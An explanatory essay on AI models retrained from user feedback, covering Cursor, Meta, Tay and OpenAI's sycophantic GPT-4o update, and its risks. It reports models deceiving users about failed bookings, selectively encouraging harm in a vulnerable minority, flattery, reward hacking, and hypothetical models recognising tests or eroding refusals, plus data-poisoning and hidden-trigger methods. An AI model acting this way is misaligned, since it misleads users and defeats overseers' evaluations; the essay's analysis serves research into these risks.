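This is a much larger gain than Composer's, but not all of it came from experience. During those months, engineers kept improving how the system extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed the examples. In a separate test on Python code, the model's output became more similar to the real code, with some dips, as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, which suggests that the amount of experience matters. The method assumes that the programmer's final code is right, but Dong and colleagues at Tencent acknowledge that this code may be a quick workaround.

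A user's next message in a conversation can serve the same purpose as the programmer's final code. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) adapts the self-distillation method SDPO to use that message as feedback on the model's reply. Training on real conversations from the WildChat collection made the model better at following instructions without harming its other abilities. In the furniture shop, however, the message after the mistaken refund was a thank-you, which gave no sign of the mistake.

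Most developers also can't see as much as Cursor and Tencent, which make the editor where the work happens and so can watch what happens to each suggestion. Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who introduced Online Experiential Learning, point out that a developer's servers usually can't access the place where a model is working. The company that rents a model to the furniture shop, for example, can't look in the shop's accounts. The outcomes of a model's work also tend to appear as text, such as an error message, rather than as a reward.

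### Slower loops with paid judges

When there is no final code to check, developers rely more on people they pay to judge the results. Meta used this approach for the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Co-author Jason Weston had also worked on the self-feeding chatbot and both versions of BlenderBot 3.

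For each new version, Meta sampled recent conversations, asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and trained reward models on their answers. It also tested five kinds of user reaction, including emoji and written feedback, but found most of them too noisy. It used only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, to help select training examples.

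In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions increased how many people used the characters and how much those people used them. The largest gains were 8.8 and 19.4 per cent respectively. The exception, version 12, reduced the amount of use by 2.9 per cent. The reward model had scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7 per cent on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treat anything above 65 per cent as a warning.

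Meta assigned people to versions at random, so these tests are good evidence that retraining increased engagement, as intended. But a character can keep someone chatting without benefiting them.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its developers trained it on records of earlier conversations and periodically pick out live cases that it handled badly. In a four-week test with real users, the assistant gathered complete information in 93 per cent of cases.

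The systems differ in whether the feedback includes a better answer as well as a verdict, and in how often their weights change:

| System | Feedback from use | Does it show what was wanted? | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding chatbot | People's responses and their answers to its question | Often | Periodic retraining |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with reasons | No | About ten months |
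| Cursor Tab | Acceptance or rejection | Only when the user accepts | 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Whether edits last, and follow-up messages | Sometimes | About 5 hours |
| Echo | The code the programmer ended up with | Yes | Not reported |
| Meta's characters | Users' reactions, alongside annotators' preferences | Sometimes | About a month |

### How one mistake could reach a later model

Most developers don't update a model while it is in use, but they may train its successor on records of how people used it. For example, Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from records of programmers working with agents.

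Such records contain mistakes as well as corrections. In Composer's loop, a reward distinguishes the two, but a model trained only to predict the records learns to predict both. This might still be useful, because Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned to improve by predicting the histories of agents that were improving, and a record of someone correcting an agent has a similar structure. But without labels to tell mistakes from corrections, the model could just as well learn to make the mistake and wait for the correction.

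A record is available only if the user's contract and settings allow it. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets rules for Copilot much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Individuals can turn off training on their inputs, outputs and code snippets, and GitHub excludes accounts that organisations provide. Cursor uses a setting called Privacy Mode. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Cursor's September 2026 terms, under which Cursor will not train on customer data when the setting is on. When it is off, Cursor may use prompts, code and editor actions.

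These policies protect trade secrets, but as a result, agents working inside companies, which are the most like Patel's new employee, contribute least to training.

Suppose a programmer with Privacy Mode off asks Composer to calculate refund deadlines for the furniture shop. Composer writes code that counts 30 days from delivery. The programmer deletes the code and writes, "No, the 30 days run from purchase." Several things have to happen before this correction can improve a later model.

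Cursor's software first has to interpret the deletion and the message as a bad outcome. It then combines the resulting penalty with the rewards from other users' sessions. If the programmer's session ran to 100,000 tokens and the cycle collected two billion, the session makes up one part in 20,000 of the data. The penalty might make the model very slightly less likely to count from delivery in similar situations, but only if other users' sessions don't have the opposite effect. If the new version passes Cursor's tests, everyone using Composer gets it about five hours after the cycle began, though the programmer may see no difference the next morning.

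On the slower route, the company would store the conversation until it assembled data for its next model. Filters might remove the conversation, and months could pass before the next model was released. If the conversation was kept, that model would be trained on the programmer's explanation, which the reward alone doesn't preserve. But the model couldn't learn that the explanation applied to only one shop unless the record made this clear.

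### Whose lesson the model learns

When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital mentioned Tab, Javed accepted it and Composer as real examples of continual learning. Their weights change because of what happens in use, so Sutton's remark that the weights never change does not apply to them. But Javed objected that they learn from everyone at once. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific, and said, "I don't want to fight with 100,000 other people."

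A simple example shows what would happen in such a fight. Suppose that nine in ten shops count the 30 days from purchase and one in ten counts from delivery. They all use the same model, nothing in its context reveals which rule applies, and *p* is the probability that it counts from purchase. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The reward is highest when *p* is 1, so training pushes the model towards always counting from purchase. Nine shops then get the right answer every time, and the tenth never does. Training on the final corrected answers, as Echo does, would instead lead to *p* = 0.9, because the model learns to match the proportions in its data. The tenth shop would still get the wrong answer nine times out of ten, however many corrections it sent, because the other shops' answers would outnumber its own.

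The problem disappears if the context states the shop's rule. Pooled training can then teach the model to look for that rule and follow it, which helps all ten shops. The interviewer suggested this split, with shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed accepts it only if the weights can change too. His objection is strongest for lessons that nobody has managed to write down, such as an editor's sense of what one podcast's audience likes.

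Evidence from Echo suggests that many lessons from use apply beyond the users they came from. The model had trained on the work of Tencent Cloud's developers, but when Dong and colleagues at Tencent gave it to outside users, the acceptance rate rose from 25.01 to 37.55 per cent. The gain was at least as large as among Tencent Cloud's own developers. Pooling data from many users is an efficient way to teach lessons that are useful everywhere. Nobody tested a version trained for one company, so it is unknown whether one would have done even better.

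Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work whose code differs from the average. A version adapted to one organisation would not have to suit everybody else's preferences, although the organisation's employees might still disagree with each other.

Retraining a model on its own use is difficult because it takes a lot of data. Cursor says that its rewards are noisy and that it needs large batches to make progress. If collecting a batch from all of its users takes two hours, an organisation with a thousandth of the traffic would need 2,000 hours, or almost three months. One person would need far longer. Methods designed to learn more from each correction, such as Echo and SDPO, could shorten the wait.

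Feedback will also arrive less often as agents take on longer jobs. Composer currently gets feedback from users within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. It also expects the feedback to be clearer, because people will judge finished work rather than individual edits. That feedback would still not identify which of the agent's many actions had caused a problem.

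## What goes wrong when models learn from users, and why weights stay fixed

Cursor can put new weights into Composer about every five hours, so frequent updates from real use are technically possible, but most developers still release one fixed version at a time. A single furniture shop keeps its model's weights fixed largely because of technical limits, since it has too few corrections to train on and risks catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights are mostly a choice for a developer with millions of users, and earlier attempts to learn from users help explain why developers make that choice.

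### What Tay learned

The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people it talked to. Within 16 hours it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or favourable to Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

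The evidence that Tay learned racism from its users is weak, though people often describe it that way. Many of its offensive tweets came from users who wrote "repeat after me", a command that made Tay post whatever came next. Members of the message board 4chan had been provoking Tay for almost six hours when someone there posted instructions for using the command. Repeating a sentence on request would count as learning only if it changed what Tay later told other people, and there is no good public evidence that it did.

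Tay also wrote some offensive replies of its own. When someone asked whether the Holocaust happened, it answered, "It was made up." That reply could have come from that day's conversations or from the text Microsoft used to build Tay. We would need Tay's answers to the same question from before the attack to tell which. The episode mainly shows that strangers will try to misuse a public chatbot.

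### The update that flattered people

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clearer case, because its training did use people's reactions. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

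Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. The company finished the release on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

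GPT-4o became too flattering even though its weights were fixed while people were using it. The fixed weights did make the problem easier to undo, because OpenAI could restore the previous version. If the weights had changed a little after every conversation, the company would first have had to work out when the flattery began.

### Learning whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how badly a model could misbehave after training on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, already safety-trained model. It talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users' reactions became thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. After each round of training on these labels, the updated model held the next round of conversations. The researchers used four settings,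 with a total of 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Hearing that all is well | To claim success, or to put the user off booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
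| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, but all the simulated users initially rewarded it, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the test in the first setting with only 2 per cent of users rewarding encouragement and the rest rewarding good advice. The model learned to encourage the 2 per cent and give everyone else good advice. The descriptions of the vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could still identify them when the descriptions contained other clues instead.

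A calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose a reply that pleases the user earns 1 and any other reply earns 0. A model that always gives good advice earns 0.98 on average, and one that always encourages harm earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and gives each the reply it likes, earns 1. The gain over always giving good advice is only 0.02, but rewards from the 98 per cent do not counteract it, because the model still gives them good advice. Unlike the shop with the unusual rule in the earlier example, the minority can be identified from the context, and the model uses that information to harm them.

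The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly successful. Ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change after training on user feedback, and did not change at all when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

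The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they didn't test real people, partly for ethical reasons. Their models are also old and small, although the effect appeared in versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion weights. The result for the 2 per cent matters most, because it doesn't depend on most people behaving like the simulated users.

Training on real reactions has produced milder oddities. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which people tend to give as they finish a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in a conversation that hadn't ended. Composer's broken tool calls exploited its reward in a similar way.

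### Approval and being right

Approval is a consequence of what a model does, but it reflects how the user felt at the time, as the lamp customer's thanks did. People can approve of a wrong answer because they share the misconception behind it or because the harm comes later.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could give people false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. The most common severe type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent in as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some people later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and a rating from the time of the conversation can't reflect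 that regret.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more agreeable. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability *p* before training. In the simplest case, every reply that agrees earns *r*₁ and every reply that corrects the user earns *r*₀. Ideal training then changes the probability of agreement to

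p′ = p e^(βr₁) / [p e^(βr₁) + (1 − p) e^(βr₀)]

where β sets how strongly training favours reward. If *p* is 0.2, β is 1 and agreement earns one point more than correction, *p*′ is 0.40. If correction earns one point more, *p*′ is 0.08. Training on preferences can therefore reduce flattery as well as increase it. A model that almost never agrees with a falsehood to begin with will also change little. If *p* is 0.001, an extra point for agreement raises it only to about 0.003.

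The researchers then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first answer. For each question, the reward models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly sampled several replies and kept the one with the highest score, the language model agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

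Shapira and colleagues also suspect that ratings are more biased when they come from the person who asked the question, who may judge the reply by the same false belief that shaped the question. They have not tested this. If they are right, models would learn better from an independent judge's ratings than from users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Poisoned feedback

Some feedback is deliberately dishonest. In simulations with small open models, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that one person with an ordinary account, using only prompts and ratings, could make a model favour false statements in multiple-choice tests and write less secure code for everybody. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Adding far more honest feedback did little to cancel the effect.

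The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer an open question. False facts rarely appeared in these answers unless there was a lot of dishonest feedback. Commercial developers may also have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test.

A developer can test a suspicious batch of data for such an attack by training a trial copy of the model on it, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a harmful batch can pass this test. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated text. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained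 on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Clarke and colleagues explain this by noting that, in the first 5,000 examples, the name always appears with the task of listing numbers. Training can therefore link German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without German, so the name becomes the better predictor of German, and a name can come up in any conversation.

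The effect also occurred with examples of reward hacking, which the researchers paired with an instruction that invited it. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent but didn't change the rate under a normal instruction. Neither experiment used feedback from users. Both trained on the mixed data in a single run, so they don't show directly what would happen if the clean data arrived weeks later, as it might in a model that keeps learning. However, the results show that a developer can't judge a batch of data only by the effect it has on its own.

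### Tests that go out of date

A developer or a government institute usually tests a fixed set of weights before release, and the public then uses those same weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), this is no longer true once a model learns in use, because learning changes the weights that passed the tests.

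Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant, which might learn how to break into systems from security researchers who discuss the subject for good reasons. It might also refuse less and less, because many people who argue with a refusal are legitimate users and are usually satisfied when it gives in. It could learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. Catastrophic forgetting could also erode its refusals, because safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else a model learns.

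These scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the Initiative's January 2026 article, leading models were still some way from learning like this. But the models that Williams and colleagues trained had already shown something close to the second and third scenarios. They learned to give in to the users who rewarded it, and standard tests did not detect the change.

One remedy is to test every new version before release, as Cursor does. A five-hour cycle leaves time for automated tests, but not for experts to spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities. If a model learns from every interaction, it will also learn from the tests, and may get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore also suggests measures such as logging what the model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, and limiting how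 far a model may drift before someone has to test it again.

A drift limit is hard to set because a dangerous update can produce less measured drift than a harmless one. Suppose the developer measures drift by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's choices and the tested model's. A harmless update raises the chance of a friendly greeting from 50 to 60 per cent in every conversation, which gives an average divergence of about 0.02. A dangerous update affects only one request in every 10,000 conversations, but it cuts the chance that the model refuses that request from 99 to 1 per cent. Its average divergence is about 0.00045, less than a fortieth of the harmless update's.

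Researchers might do better to look inside the network and check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals have survived each update. These checks could be quick enough to run on every batch of training data. But existing methods for finding these mechanisms assume that the network stays the same, and nobody has mature tools for tracking the mechanisms through training.

Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because the policy π(a | c; θ) also depends on the context. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after a single accepted cheat appeared in their context. Tests of an agent with an empty memory may not describe the same agent after six months of notes. Mistakes in memory are easier to remove than mistakes in the weights, but somebody has to notice them first.

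### Weights for one customer

Information is hard to remove from weights, which is also a privacy problem. If a customer asks the furniture shop to delete her address, the shop can erase the note that contains it. If the address has gone into a model's weights, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again without it. Attackers can sometimes get a model to reproduce text from its training data, so a pooled model could reveal one shop's records to another shop's customers. Separate weights for each shop would stop leaks between shops, but not between customers of the same shop.

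Separate weights also make a model more expensive to run. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, and a server saves time by reading them once for many users. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. If 64 shops share it, the server can read those 16 gigabytes once and produce a token for every shop. If each shop has its own version, the server has to read 1,024 gigabytes to produce the same 64 tokens.

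Developers can avoid storing a full copy of the model for each shop by sharing the main weights and giving each shop a small additional set, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did for their agents. If each set is 1 per cent of the model's size, 64 sets add only about 10 gigabytes. Testing is harder to reduce, because each shop's agent would behave differently and could go wrong in its own way. Williams and colleagues also expect manipulation to get worse if each user has a separate set of weights, because training could then adapt to one person's weaknesses.

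### What the law allows

The law permits systems that learn in use, but favours changes that their developers have planned. The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction describes this adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". Because the definition uses the word "may", it also covers models whose weights stay fixed.

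The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after they reach the market, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The provider must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. These duties had not yet taken effect in December 2026, and an agent that only handles refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

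The Initiative's article describes the EU AI Act as relying on a distinction between development and deployment. The Act's rules on continued learning show that its drafters expected some systems to keep learning after deployment. But the rules don't exempt changes that nobody foresaw, such as a model coming to flatter users more.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. In 2022, Congress changed the law to let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. A device could therefore legally learn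 from local experience, as Javed wants, if the manufacturer had set the limits beforehand.

### The case against freezing

Freezing the weights also has a drawback, because every copy of a model makes the same mistakes until someone intervenes. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and holds 10 million conversations a day. It will do so about 100 times a day, or 18,000 times in six months, even if the first person to receive the advice complains. When GPT-4o began to flatter people, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality for all of them, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

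Developers can edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did, or add a filter, both of which are quicker than releasing a new model. The argument against freezing weights is therefore strongest for faults that return after a correction, like Claudius's discounts.

Freezing weights could also leave people unprepared for models that learn in use. Businesses want agents that stop repeating mistakes after a correction, so developers have a strong incentive to build such models. If they succeed, much of today's safety work will rest on a false assumption, because pre-release tests, documents that describe a model's abilities and accident investigations all rely on knowing which weights were in use. The Initiative's article argues for developing replacements for these methods now, while there is time.

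Researchers can't learn much about drift from models that never change. They could start with a product like Cursor's Tab, because its weights change often and a bad suggestion usually wastes only a moment of a programmer's time.
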